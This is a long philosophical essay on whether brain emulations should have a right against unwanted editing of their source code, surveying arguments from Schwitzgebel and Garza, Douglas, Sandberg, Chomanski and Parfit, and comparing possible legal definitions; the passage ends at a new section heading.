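Hanson doubts that employers would need so much loyalty. In his Overcoming Bias post, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains cheaply. For example, a copy could agree before starting that its life would end when it could no longer pay for computing time. He also thinks constantly returning to one saved version would hold back innovation, because copies doing different jobs learn different things and there may be no easy way to merge them.

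Hanson's argument weakens the economic case for editing, but it is less reassuring about how emulations would be treated. He accepts that there would be some selection for people who agreed peacefully to such terms. An employer who could find one very compliant person and make a million copies would have little reason to alter anyone else, and a right against manipulation would not help those copies.

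Governments might want loyalty more than productivity. Shulman suggests that a government could copy the saved state of one trusted emulation billions of times to staff an army, a police force and a civil service that all thought alike. It could use them to defend a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that governments might force people to accept edits that made them loyal, and that criminals might edit victims to exploit them. Employers, religious authorities, political movements and families could pressure people to accept edits without force.

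Shulman thinks national bans might not last. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that permitted self-sacrificing workers could soon overpower one that didn't, and others might drop their rules to keep up. This forecast is speculative and depends on the productivity gains that Hanson disputes.

War would provide a motive even if Hanson is right about ordinary business. An invader who kills a human population destroys much of what the country produces. As Bostrom and Shulman point out, an attacker who hacked or replaced a population of digital minds could leave the hardware intact and take over its output.

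## Reasons for and against recognising the right

Employers, governments and invaders could all gain from editing emulations, and most of the edits they would want would clearly harm someone. Proponents of a right against editing must also address harder cases, such as an unwanted edit that makes a miserable emulation happy, or an operator who could edit an emulation at any moment but never does. The five main arguments for the right have different implications for these cases.

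### The same protection as a human

It is wrong to slip a colleague a drug that makes her loyal to the firm, however well the drug works. If an emulation of her thinks and feels as she does, altering it for the same purpose should be wrong too, unless someone can point to a difference that matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, give this kind of argument a general form. Applied to editing, it has three premises:

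1. Directly altering a human's mind against their will is wrong, unless there is a very strong reason to do it.
2. If an act wrongs one being but would not wrong another, some relevant difference between the two must explain why.
3. A faithful emulation does not differ from a human in any relevant way.

It follows that editing a faithful emulation against its will is wrong, unless there is a very strong reason to do it.

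Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Schwitzgebel and Garza defend a version of it by arguing that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. On their view, what a being is made of matters only if it affects how the being thinks, feels or relates to others. Bostrom and Shulman propose a similar principle of "substrate non-discrimination", under which two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of.

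Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue from gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced a small part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that contributed identically to her psychology, she would keep her rights. If they repeated this until nothing biological was left, she should still have those rights. The argument gives weaker support to rights for emulations that run on ordinary computers. The artificial parts in the woman's brain would interact physically, so someone who thinks consciousness requires neuromorphic hardware could accept the argument and still deny that such an emulation has any rights.

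Smith rejects the third premise because he thinks machine minds would only be very sophisticated programs. If emulations have no experiences, he may well be right that nobody owes them anything. But he also thinks we have no duties to anything manufactured, which is much harder to defend for a being that can suffer. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a couple, Ana and Vijay, who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. Ana and Vijay point out that he had eight happy years and that they would never have had him if they had expected to support him until he was eighteen, but this obviously doesn't excuse killing him. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that people who make a conscious being owe it more than they owe a stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and often for what it is like.

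The law professor F. Patrick Hubbard reached the opposite conclusion to Smith about legal rights. He argues in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011) that an artifact should own itself if it can think and communicate in complex ways, has a sense of self and a plan for its life, and can live in a community with others. A working emulation of an ordinary adult would meet these criteria.

Smith also argues that measuring moral worth individual by individual and moment by moment would end universal human rights. When Dvorsky said in a talk that only beings with subjective awareness have moral worth, The New Atlantis (2010) raised a similar problem by asking about babies and people in comas. This is a good objection to a strict awareness test. Under such a test, an operator could pause an emulation and edit it while it experienced nothing, without wronging anyone. The argument from no relevant difference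 doesn't need the test, because it takes human rights for granted and compares emulations with humans. Schwitzgebel and Garza also allow past and future psychological properties to count, which would protect both the coma patient and the paused emulation.

Aaronson raised the most plausible relevant difference, which is that emulations can have duplicates. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that this could change what people owe them. If one being split into five and one of the five died ten minutes later, that would seem less tragic than the death of someone unique. But a backup is a weaker excuse for editing an emulation than for killing one, because restoring it would erase whatever the emulation had learned since the edit. Nor does being able to reverse an edit excuse it, just as drugging a colleague is not excused by the drug wearing off.

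The New Atlantis also found an apparent contradiction in Dvorsky's claim that a mind's substrate doesn't matter. A right over one's source code is meaningless for humans, so if machines need one, substrate does seem to matter.

Substrate can change what threatens a person without changing their moral status. A ban on tampering with other people's pacemakers protects only people who have pacemakers, but it doesn't give them a higher status. They have the same right not to be killed as everyone else, and are vulnerable to an unusual way of being killed. Bostrom and Shulman argue similarly that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction from equivalent biological minds because they are so much easier to copy.

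This reply solves the problem, but it makes the right over source code less fundamental than Dvorsky's list suggests, because it becomes one application of a broader right that humans also have. Its supporters therefore still have to show that humans have this broader right, which the first premise assumes.

### Changing a mind without giving it reasons

People change one another's minds all the time without asking. Telling a stranger to look at the sunset, or telling him off for dropping litter, alters his mental states but does him no wrong. Directly altering an emulation's source code must differ from this in some way.

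A common argument for the right is that manipulating an emulation's source code bypasses the person's reasons. An emulated accountant might want to leave her employer for a competitor. If a colleague tells her that the competitor is about to go bankrupt, she can check the story and decide that it is false. If an operator instead weakens the connections in her emulated brain that sustain her wish to leave, she has nothing to check, and the wish fades whether or not leaving would be a good idea.

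William Ratoff argues in *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons. He thinks influencing someone's thinking is fully permissible only if it tries to engage their rational faculties, so the right also protects against subliminal messages and advertising that gives no reasons. Thomas Douglas describes a narrower right in his book *Protecting Minds* (2026). It protects against some, but not all, of the changes that people make to others' minds through processes that don't respond to the reasons for and against the change.

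Neither formula explains by itself why bypassing someone's reasons would wrong them, since coffee bypasses the drinker's reasons too. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, looks for the explanation in a series of invented cases. In one, Lucien is gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and runs a small current through the mood centres of his brain. His mood is much better for a week, and the current has no other direct effects. Lucien has benefited, but his housemate still seems to have wronged him.

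Douglas then changes the story several times, each time removing one possible explanation of the wrong.

| Version | What is different | What can no longer explain the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | A brain tumour fixes Lucien's level of gloom, so he could not have changed it himself | Lucien lost control over his mood |
| Spiked coffee | A barista's drug had already caused the gloom | Lucien's mood became less independent of other people |
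| Dream modulation | The drug and the current affect only the mood of dreams that Lucien never remembers | The housemate interfered with Lucien's reasoning or choices |

In the dream version, the housemate has still touched Lucien's head and altered his brain, so the wrong might be purely bodily. To test this, Douglas imagines a current that changes the brain just as much without affecting any mental state. Applying this current seems less serious than altering the dream, or at least wrong in a different way. He concludes that a right against interference with the mind, separate from the right against interference with the body, best explains the difference.

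In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) compare two cases. A well-meaning barista secretly puts a mild antidepressant in one customer's coffee and a mild asthma drug in another's. The bodily intrusion is about the same, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or wrong in an additional way. They do not claim that such intuitions settle whether the law should recognise a right to mental integrity, and they say they are "not at all convinced" that their three rationales succeed.

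The tumour case is a problem for a rival account of mental integrity. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* describes this "mental control view", on which the right protects people's control over their own minds. One supporter defines mental integrity as a person's mastery of their mental states. But Lucien had no mastery of his gloom to lose, and few people have much control over their moods, so this account would leave much of mental life unprotected.

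Douglas calls his case of a brain change with no mental effect "scientifically fantastic", but such changes would be routine for an emulation. Moving the accountant to a faster computer that calculated the same results would physically change everything she ran on without changing any of her thoughts. If Douglas is correct, this would not infringe her right against mental interference, though she might object to it on other grounds.

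The argument depends on intuitions, and the one about the dream is weak. Douglas himself says only that the housemate wrongs Lucien "at least mildly". A reader could reasonably think that, setting aside the electrodes, brightening a dream nobody remembers doesn't wrong anyone. But that reader can still accept a narrower right against interference with reasoning and choice, which would protect the accountant's wish to leave.

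The right Douglas describes is also more limited than it may sound. He defines a person as having a right if others owe them a duty, even if stronger considerations can outweigh that duty. People can waive the right by consenting, and trivial interference may not infringe it.

The seriousness of an interference may depend on which mental state it changes. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short piece about his book, Douglas suggests that a state can be important because many others depend on it, such as the belief that science is a reliable guide to the truth. It can also be important because the person cares about it, such as an attachment to a friend who died long ago. The number of connections an operator changed would therefore be a poor measure of how badly the operator had wronged an emulation. Douglas is unsure whether later effects count, for example whether secretly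 giving someone a mood-lifting drug is worse if they then develop a passion for model trains.

### Owning oneself

Douglas's second argument for the right is based on self-ownership. John Locke held that people own themselves. If they do, and their minds are part of themselves, then they own their minds and can exclude others from them, just as a homeowner can keep out a burglar.

Self-ownership may support a right over the mind better than a right over the body. Douglas and Forsberg quote the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who argue that a person's mind constitutes them even more than their body does, so anyone who accepts ownership of the body has a compelling reason to accept ownership of the mind. Douglas and Forsberg add that, on some accounts of the self, a person is their mind and the body is a container. An emulation that had left one body behind would be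 a good example of such a person.

But Locke thought people own what they produce by their labour, so the company that scanned the brain and built the model could claim to own the emulation. Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of the child is a good reply here too, since raising a child takes years of work and doesn't make the parents its owners. They think giving a psychologically human-equivalent being a lower moral status because it is legally property is about as odious as doing so was with human slaves. The company might still own the building and the computers, but that wouldn't entitle it to alter the emulation running on them.

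A bigger difficulty with self-ownership is that owners can sell what they own, so an emulation short of money could sell its protection. A defender of self-ownership could reply that this kind of property can't be sold, but would then need a reason that doesn't come from ownership.

In *Morphological Freedom*, based on a 2001 talk, Sandberg (2013) gives a different argument for a similar right. The title is his term for the freedom to modify oneself, which he treats as an extension of the right to one's body. He starts from the rights to life and to seek happiness. People need to act freely to survive, and also to pursue happiness, because they disagree about what it is. They cannot act freely if others can coerce or alter their bodies, so they also need a right to their bodies. Together, freedom and this right give people a right to change their own bodies if their happiness requires it.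 Sandberg sees no dividing line between body and mind, so the right includes changing one's own brain. It also means that nobody may force a change on anyone else.

His example is a government official who wants disabled people to accept cures because their support is expensive. Many would welcome a cure, but others see their disability as part of who they are and would experience a forced cure as an attack on their dignity. The official could seriously wrong these people by forcing a cure on them, even while sincerely believing that it was good for society.

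Sandberg also has a political reason for combining the freedom to change with protection from forced change. He expects rules that rest only on fear of a technology to lose support as people get used to it. A right that also lets people use the technology on themselves gives them a lasting reason to defend it. This might work well for emulations, since many of them would probably want to edit themselves.

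Another article in The New Atlantis describes morphological freedom as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its logical extreme. This is mainly an objection to the freedom to modify oneself. Someone who thinks people should leave their bodies alone has no reason to let an operator alter those bodies by force, and may have an extra reason to forbid it.

Sandberg's argument leaves out the case where emulations most need it. He limits it to informed, consenting adults and sets aside some special cases, including deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. He reasonably says that every ethical system has hard cases at its edges. But changes to motivation are a central case for emulations, because a firm or government that wanted loyal workers would try to change their motivation.

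### Edits that help

The most obvious reason not to edit someone is that it will probably hurt them. If an act is wrong when it leaves somebody worse off, most forced edits would be wrong, and those that caused terror or confusion would be worse than those that caused mild boredom. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of ownership or reasons. It would also protect an emulated mouse, which could suffer even though it almost certainly couldn't have a view about its source code.

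A standard based only on welfare would permit forced edits that help. By this standard, Lucien's housemate did nothing wrong, and an operator who could cheer up a gloomy emulation without side effects could ignore its refusal. The operator might even have a duty to make the edit. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that whoever runs a simulated world full of conscious beings has something like the obligations of a god, probably including an obligation to prevent needless suffering. If only welfare mattered, the easiest way to meet that obligation might be to edit the beings so that they suffer less.

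Most people think it is possible to wrong someone without harming them. Douglas and Forsberg imagine an intruder who creeps into a bedroom and injects the sleeper with a tiny amount of sterile saline. The sleeper notices no effect, but the intruder has still done something worse than entering the room without permission.

A defender of the welfare argument can reply that a strict rule does more good than letting operators decide case by case. Douglas and Forsberg point out that the reason states shouldn't alter people's minds could be that doing so would typically do more harm than good, even if nobody has a right against it. Sandberg gives one reason to expect this. People's mistakes about their own lives mostly harm themselves, but a central authority imposes its mistakes on everybody. An operator could similarly apply one bad edit to a million copies of an emulation in an afternoon.

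This is a good argument for caution while operators understand little about the brains they are editing, but it weakens as they learn more. If they could test an edit on copies and reliably predict its effects, forbidding helpful edits would have a real downside and fewer benefits. Emulations would then lose their protection just as editing became most effective.

It is also unclear how to measure whether an edit helped. Suppose an operator makes the accountant enjoy work that she used to hate. She now loves her job, but by her old standards she is worse off, because she has lost the ambition that would have got her out. If only her feelings afterwards count, an operator could justify almost any edit by also making her content with it. Judging the edit by her earlier wishes avoids this, but it makes the welfare argument depend on her will, which it was supposed to avoid.

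### Power that nobody uses

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, an operator can wrong an emulation even without editing it. Republicans in this sense think people are unfree if they live under someone else's arbitrary power, even if that person never uses it. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may go years without a beating, but only because the master prefers it that way. An emulation whose operator could rewrite it at will would be in a similar position, so the operator would wrong it by keeping that power unchecked.

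Chomanski examines this kind of dependence using a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. Person B is vulnerable to person A if B lacks something B needs to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable if other people could also supply the thing, if B needs it less, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse.

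The definition fits an emulation's need for electricity or computing time, which several companies could supply, and a second supplier makes the emulation safer. It fits editing less neatly, because the emulation needs everyone with access to its files to leave them alone. Giving a second administrator the password therefore makes it more exposed.

Chomanski sees two differences between an emulation's vulnerability and the risks adults often take on purpose, such as falling in love or getting on a plane. Friends and lovers don't usually control whether a person survives, and people choose these risks, whereas an emulation can't agree to anything before it exists. He compares its position to a very small child's, except that the emulation would have an adult's abilities and might stay vulnerable for its entire life. The point about choice is weaker if an emulation is the same person as the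 human who agreed to the scan. But agreeing to a scan isn't the same as agreeing to permanent control by whoever ends up running the computer.

Chomanski tests whether such power is wrong in itself with a story about a man, Balthasar. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the child will have Chomanski's mind-altering implant, and only Balthasar will be able to control it.

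In the first version, everyone in Balthasar's world can always be relied on to do what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it, because there is no risk of abuse. In the second version, people are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy making others suffer. Accepting would clearly be wrong, and supervision wouldn't help, since the supervisors would be just as cruel. The real world lies somewhere between the two. Chomanski concludes that whether it is permissible to make someone this vulnerable depends largely on how others can be expected to use their power.

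A republican would object to his verdict on the first version, because Balthasar has power over the child's every thought as it grows up. He happens to be good, but the child has no way to make him stay good. On the republican view, depending on another person's goodwill is itself a wrong, even when that goodwill is perfect.

The story isn't a clean test of this disagreement, because the embryo's only alternative is never to live. A decent life under Balthasar's power may be better than none, so he could be right to accept even if the power is objectionable. A cleaner test would have the genie return when the child has grown up and offer to transfer the controls to her with no drawback. Suppose Balthasar refused, saying truthfully that he would never press a button. She would have a serious complaint against him, even though her welfare and thoughts would be unchanged. The republicans seem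 right about this case.

Chomanski could answer that a perfectly just Balthasar would hand over the controls. That may be true, but Chomanski would then be conceding the republican point, because justice would require Balthasar to give up the power as well as refrain from using it.

A consistent republican would therefore ask for more than Dvorsky's clause, which forbids manipulation but leaves the operator able to do it. They would want emulations to control access to their own files where possible, and checks on anyone else who kept access. But as Chomanski stresses, the people who enforce these safeguards would also have power over emulations.

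The republican argument can't demand that emulations be free of all dependence, because someone has to maintain their hardware. Republicans object to arbitrary power, so they can accept a technician who needs the emulation's permission and answers to a court. The argument also doesn't explain why erasing someone's love for their children is worse than adjusting their taste in music, if the operator had the same unchecked power to do either. The importance of the mental state and the harm to the person explain the difference better.

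### Whether a separate right is needed

If people already have a general right against interference with their minds, a special right for emulations might be redundant. There is a similar debate about "neurorights", which would specifically protect people from unwanted use of neurotechnology. In *Protecting the mental realm*, Timo Istace recommends finding out what existing human rights protect before claiming new ones are necessary.

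Douglas faces a version of the same objection. If nobody can alter a mind without altering a body, the right against bodily interference may already protect the mind. He replies that two rights can attach to one thing and forbid different acts. The owner of a book can object if somebody burns it, while the author can object if somebody plagiarises it. Similarly, one person might own a lump of clay and another the statue made from it. Slightly reshaping the statue's face might infringe only the right over the statue, while replacing worn pieces with fresh clay might infringe only the right over the clay.

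For an emulation, bodily rights would be a particularly poor substitute for this right. Sandberg has suggested that the hardware is in a sense an emulation's body, but an operator could edit the emulation remotely without touching the hardware. Douglas and Forsberg describe a similar case between humans, in which a woman sneaks into her housemate's room and reduces the pain in his sore leg by holding magnets just above his scalp. She never touches him, so the law might struggle to treat this as a bodily violation, although she has clearly interfered with his mind.

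The objection that a new right would be redundant is stronger against a right over source code. A general right against mental interference would already forbid an operator from erasing a memory or implanting a loyalty, whichever file they changed, so a separate right would add little as a matter of moral principle.

A specific right against source code manipulation could still be useful as a rule, because it would apply as soon as someone altered the emulation's files. An operator might alter a saved state that wasn't running, or plant an instruction that would change the emulation's loyalties next year. Neither act would change any mental state yet, so it is uncertain whether a general right against mental interference would forbid it before the damage began.

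Such a rule might also be easier to enforce. Douglas and Forsberg discuss the objection that courts can't protect minds properly because changes in mental states are hard to identify. They think better brain imaging may help with humans. With an emulation, an inspector could compare today's files with yesterday's and find every altered value, but would still have to work out which changes came from ordinary learning.

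## How the right could be defined

The right would need to specify which alterations to an emulation's files it forbids, because finding an alteration wouldn't be enough to show a violation. Several existing treaties protect mental integrity, but *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* notes that none explains what mental integrity is.

Even Dvorsky's word "manipulated" may be too narrow. Douglas imagines a devious neuroscientist who uses brain stimulation to alter someone's beliefs. On some influential accounts, this counts as manipulation only if the victim ends up with a false, irrational or otherwise faulty state of mind. An operator who secretly gave an emulation a true belief would then not have manipulated it. A definition therefore has to specify which acts the right forbids and who has a duty not to do them.

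### Claims, powers and immunities

Philosophers and lawyers often analyse rights using a scheme from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* applies it to owning a computer. The owner has a *claim* that other people not use the computer, which means they have a duty to her not to use it. She has a *power* to change that claim, for example by lending or selling the computer. She has an *immunity* because nobody else can lend or sell it for her. She also has a *privilege* to use it herself, which means only that she has no duty not to.

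An emulation's right over its own mind could have the same four parts. Other people would have a duty to the emulation not to edit it. The emulation could permit a particular edit. Nobody else could give that permission or take away the emulation's power to give it. The emulation would also be free to edit itself.

If the emulated accountant had only the claim, the operator would not be allowed to repair a fault even if she asked it to. If she had the claim and the power but no immunity, the operator could change its terms of service so that anyone who stays on its computers counts as having agreed to edits. With the immunity, the operator would still be physically able to edit her, but changing the terms would not make the edit permissible.

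A legislature might still repeal the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a protection against this in American property law: the Constitution prevents the government from simply annulling a landowner's right to sell their land. Emulations would need a similar protection, since a government that wanted loyal citizens could otherwise repeal the right and then alter their source code.

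A claim can bind one person, as a worker's claim to her wages binds her employer, or everyone, as a child's claim against abuse does. A claim against editing should bind everyone, because anyone who gets access to the emulation's files, most obviously its operator, could infringe it. An employer may not have access, so its duty would have to include not paying or pressing the operator to make the edit. Human rights typically govern what states do to people, as *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* explains, but a right that bound only states would not cover private companies, which could well operate emulations.

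The accountant's copies would have the same duty as everyone else not to edit her against her will. A copy's freedom to edit itself doesn't extend to her, even if it feels entitled to edit her because it remembers the same childhood and thinks of the two of them as one person. Similarly, one identical twin can't consent to surgery on the other.

### Three possible rules

Lawmakers could define the forbidden acts in at least three ways:

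- A *file rule* would forbid anyone to write directly to the emulation's stored files. It couldn't forbid every change to them, because forming a lasting memory changes the brain model.
- An *origin rule* would forbid every edit to the simulator program, brain model or running state, and would allow only changes that come from the emulation's own experience and thought.
- An *effect rule* would forbid anything that alters the emulation's thoughts, memories, feelings or motives, by whatever route.

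The table applies each rule to nine things that someone might do without the emulation's permission.

| What someone does | File rule | Origin rule | Effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a bug without changing behaviour | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Moves the emulation, unchanged, to new hardware | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Upgrades the simulator program | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the mind changes |
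| Pauses the emulation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Slows it down | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deletes a memory from the brain model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Raises its mood through the running state | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Feeds it false sensory input | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Persuades it with a good argument | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

A rule against changing stored files would be the easiest to check, but it would permit one of the easiest edits. An operator could raise the level of a simulated chemical while the emulated accountant was running, without writing to a stored file. An operator could also alter memories by changing the connection strengths the computer had already loaded, rather than the file on disk. The next routine backup would then save the altered accountant.

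The file rule and the origin rule would both obstruct ordinary maintenance. Suppose a million emulations run on the same simulator program, and a programmer finds a flaw that could let intruders in. Fixing it wouldn't change anyone's thoughts, but under either rule the operator would need permission from all million emulations. If one refused, the operator would have to keep an insecure version of the program running just for that emulation.

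The origin rule also allows false sensory input, because the resulting beliefs come from the emulation's own experience. An operator who wanted to keep the accountant could show her a forged news report that the competitor had gone bankrupt. Bublitz and Merkel make a similar distinction for humans, calling an intervention indirect if it passes through the senses and direct if it reaches the brain by another route.

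This distinction is harder to apply to software. Everything an emulation senses reaches it as numbers that another program writes into its sensory neurons. Shiu and colleagues simulated the taste of sugar in their fly model by making the sugar-sensing neurons fire at a chosen rate. An operator might produce the same taste by writing similar numbers one layer of neurons further in. The origin rule would treat the first as experience and the second as an edit, so lawmakers would have to define exactly where the senses stop and the brain begins.

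The effect rule handles maintenance well, because a bug fix or a move that leaves the mind unchanged doesn't infringe it. One exception is a move to a computer that could not support experience, if experience depends on the hardware. The rule's main problem is that it forbids persuasion and nearly all conversation. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel have made this objection to a right to mental integrity in general. They think such a right would demand too much, because people have no general duty not to influence one another's minds. Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* argues that answering such objections would help show what the right involves.

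Limiting the rule to harmful effects wouldn't solve the problem. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* discusses Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno's proposal that a threat to mental integrity must be direct, unauthorised and harmful. This would exclude secretly cheering someone up, which may do no harm, and the forged news report, which isn't direct. A test of harm alone would cover too much. Hazem Zohny and colleagues give the example of hearing from a loved one that you are a disappointment, which can be devastating, but nobody has a right not to hear it.

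### A combined definition

A better definition would include both the effect on the mind and how that effect comes about. Douglas's definition in his book requires a significant change to someone's mental states and a process that doesn't respond to reasons, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026). He thinks both brain stimulation and the loot boxes in computer games can infringe the right.

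Of the nine cases, this test allows the bug fix and the unchanged move, because neither alters the mind. It also allows the argument, because the accountant can weigh and reject it. It forbids deleting an important memory or significantly raising her mood. An upgrade would infringe the right only if it significantly altered her mind.

An upgrade might alter an emulation's mind by accident. A definition that covered only intended changes would leave people unprotected against serious side effects. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* makes this point with the example of compulsory drugs that cause depression. Some philosophers think unintended changes to a mind are less objectionable than intended ones, and they may be right. But an operator whose careless upgrade left a million emulations in mild despair should still count as violating the right.

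There are several kinds of false sensory input, and some are hard to classify. In one of Douglas's examples, Lucien's housemate plays a buzzing sound while Lucien sleeps. The sound resembles the buzz of a lamp that was on when Lucien heard some good news, and the association makes his dreams more pleasant. Although the sound reaches him through his ears, it gives him no reasons, so it seems to be interference. But wearing perfume on a date also influences someone without giving them reasons, and few people would call that wrong. Douglas leaves open how a definition could count the sound as interference but not the perfume.

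He puts deception in the grey area too, since a lie works by giving someone something to reason about. A human who doubts a news report can ask a friend or look at another newspaper, but an operator who controls all of an emulation's senses can forge both. The emulation then has nothing to check her reasoning against, so this degree of control should count as interference. Ordinary rules about fraud could deal with a single lie.

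Two additions would adapt the test to software. The definition should cover edits that alter the mind only later, including edits to saved states. It should also specify which files belong to the mind. Some philosophers think a diary can be part of its owner's mind, which would make tearing out a page a kind of mental interference. Douglas is willing to accept this, but he suggests that a right could instead protect only the parts of the mind inside the head. An emulation's diary and brain model may be stored on the same disk, so a court couldn't use the head as the boundary.

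With these additions, manipulating an emulation would mean significantly altering its thoughts, memories, feelings or motives, now or when it next runs, by a process that doesn't respond to its reasons. This is less precise than the file rule, and an inspector couldn't apply it just by comparing files. The origin rule could still be useful for record-keeping, by requiring operators to log and explain every edit, while the combined definition determined which edits wronged the emulation.

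### When an edit replaces the person

A large enough edit might end an emulation's life instead of injuring it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a view on which a person's survival depends on links between their mental states at different times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or continuing to hold a belief or desire. He calls someone today and someone yesterday *strongly connected* if they have at least half as many direct links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. On this view, a person survives if overlapping chains of strong connections join the earlier person to the later one, provided the links have the right kind of cause and the chains don't branch.

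Suppose an operator replaces 60 per cent of the accountant's memories, beliefs and desires overnight with a stranger's. On this view, she doesn't survive, although someone wakes up in her virtual flat and answers to her name. The edit is closer to killing her than to injuring her. It may also have created a new person, and restoring the accountant to the same computer from a backup could mean ending that person's life.

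Suppose the operator instead replaces only 1 per cent of the accountant's mind each night, chosen at random. Each morning she keeps 99 per cent of the previous day's mind, so the chain of strong connections never breaks. But slightly less than half of her original mind is left after 69 nights, and less than 3 per cent after a year. By the continuity test she has survived, even though the operator has changed her far more than the overnight edit would have. If 1 per cent is too little to count as a significant alteration, the operator has also never infringed her right.

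The problem resembles an old puzzle about baldness, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain when discussing a similar series of cases from Parfit. Losing one hair never seems to make someone bald, yet someone with no hair is clearly bald. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines a range of operations that would replace more and more of him with a replica of Greta Garbo. He would wake up as himself if nothing were replaced, and clearly would not if everything were. He finds it hard to believe that replacing a few more cells could make the difference. He thinks that in some of the middle cases, the question "Would that be me?" has no answer, even if we know everything that happened.

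If he is right, lawmakers couldn't discover the exact point at which editing becomes killing. They could choose one, as Parfit does with "at least half", or treat the wrong as more serious the more of the person is lost. The second approach seems better because the loss is gradual. It also fits Parfit's view that direct psychological connections matter more than unbroken chains of them.

The right should therefore treat a series of edits as one act. A court could compare the accountant with her state before the first edit and ask how much the edits have changed her in total. It would have to leave out ordinary forgetting, which can be extensive, since Parfit says he remembers little of any particular day twenty years earlier. It would also need to consider what the edits changed, because erasing her love for her daughter might leave over 99 per cent of her links intact and still be among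 the worst things an operator could do to her.

The narrowest psychological view of identity that Parfit describes treats edits differently. It requires continuity to have its normal cause, and radical, unwanted changes from direct tampering with the brain would break continuity of character. Forcibly changing the accountant's whole personality could then threaten her survival even if she kept every memory. But people who accept this view would also deny that a human survives if their brain is destroyed and replicated, so they would not think the emulation was the scanned human.

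On a physical view, survival requires keeping the same brain. If an emulation's computer counts as its brain, moving the emulation to a new machine might end its life, while rewriting its whole mind on the old machine would not. Bostrom and Shulman reject this result. They think moving between computers can give a mind what it wants from survival and need not be wrong if the mind consents.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave an argument that makes the physical view more attractive. He imagined learning that he was about to have a painful operation, and that the surgeon would first remove his memories and give him Napoleon's character. It seems reasonable for him to dread the pain anyway. If the accountant could reasonably dread what would happen to her after a total edit, she would presumably still exist to suffer it, so the edit would be a terrible injury but not a death. The right can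 be defined without settling this dispute, because a total edit would be among the most serious on either view.

### Editing a copy

In another of Parfit's stories, a scanner records his body without destroying it, and a machine on Mars builds a replica. When he pinches himself on Earth, the replica feels nothing. Two running copies of the accountant would be separate people in the same way. Editing one against its will would wrong that copy, even if the original had given permission.

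The original could also object to an operator editing her copy. The operator might use the copy to find an edit that would work on her, or the edited copy might sign contracts in her name or confess to something she hadn't done. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may share rights and responsibilities, for example over their reputation. But the operator has not yet manipulated the original if her own mind is unaltered.

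An operator could try to avoid wronging anyone by editing a saved state before starting it, since the resulting copy would never have existed without the edit and so might seem to have no earlier self to alter. But the copy would wake up believing it was the accountant and trusting memories the operator had changed. Parfit also argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. If so, before the operator saved her state, the accountant had reason to care about the life of anyone who would start from it, much as she cared about her own future. Editing the saved state and then running it would therefore wrong her as she was when the operator saved it.

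### Deletion, copying and mind-reading

The right not to be edited is better kept separate from the right not to be deleted, although a broad definition could treat deletion as the largest possible edit because it removes every thought an emulation has. An emulation might agree to lose a painful memory without agreeing to die, or choose to end its life without agreeing to be made loyal to a company first. An edit that replaced the whole person should infringe both rights.

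None of the three rules in the table forbids pausing or slowing an emulation, though either can do serious damage. If an operator ran the accountant at a hundredth of normal speed, an hour-long meeting would last 36 seconds for her. She would miss almost everything and might lose her job, although nobody had edited her. The right against shutdown could cover long pauses, and the real-time right mentioned in the Gizmodo article would cover slowing.

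Copying and mind-reading don't alter the original. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying separately from manipulation and murder, and compare software piracy involving digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Ienca and Andorno separate reading a mind from changing it. The four rights they propose include one to mental privacy and one to mental integrity. As Discover summarises them, the right to mental privacy concerns illegitimate access to information from the brain, while the right to mental integrity protects people from harm such as the hacking of a device connected to the brain.

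Ienca and Andorno's list also includes a right to psychological continuity, which protects a person's identity from changes they haven't agreed to. For emulations, this would largely duplicate a right against manipulation that already treated loss of identity as especially serious.

An attacker who rehearses a conversation on a stolen copy of the accountant before trying it on her could infringe several of these rights. Stealing the copy infringes the right against copying, and searching its memories for weaknesses infringes the right to privacy. Deleting the copy after each attempt ends a life that lasted one conversation. The final conversation doesn't manipulate the original if it works by giving her good reasons. But if it works only because the attacker has found a tone of voice she can't resist, the combined definition would count it as manipulation, even though the attacker never opened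 the original's files.

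## Whose consent counts when the will itself can be edited

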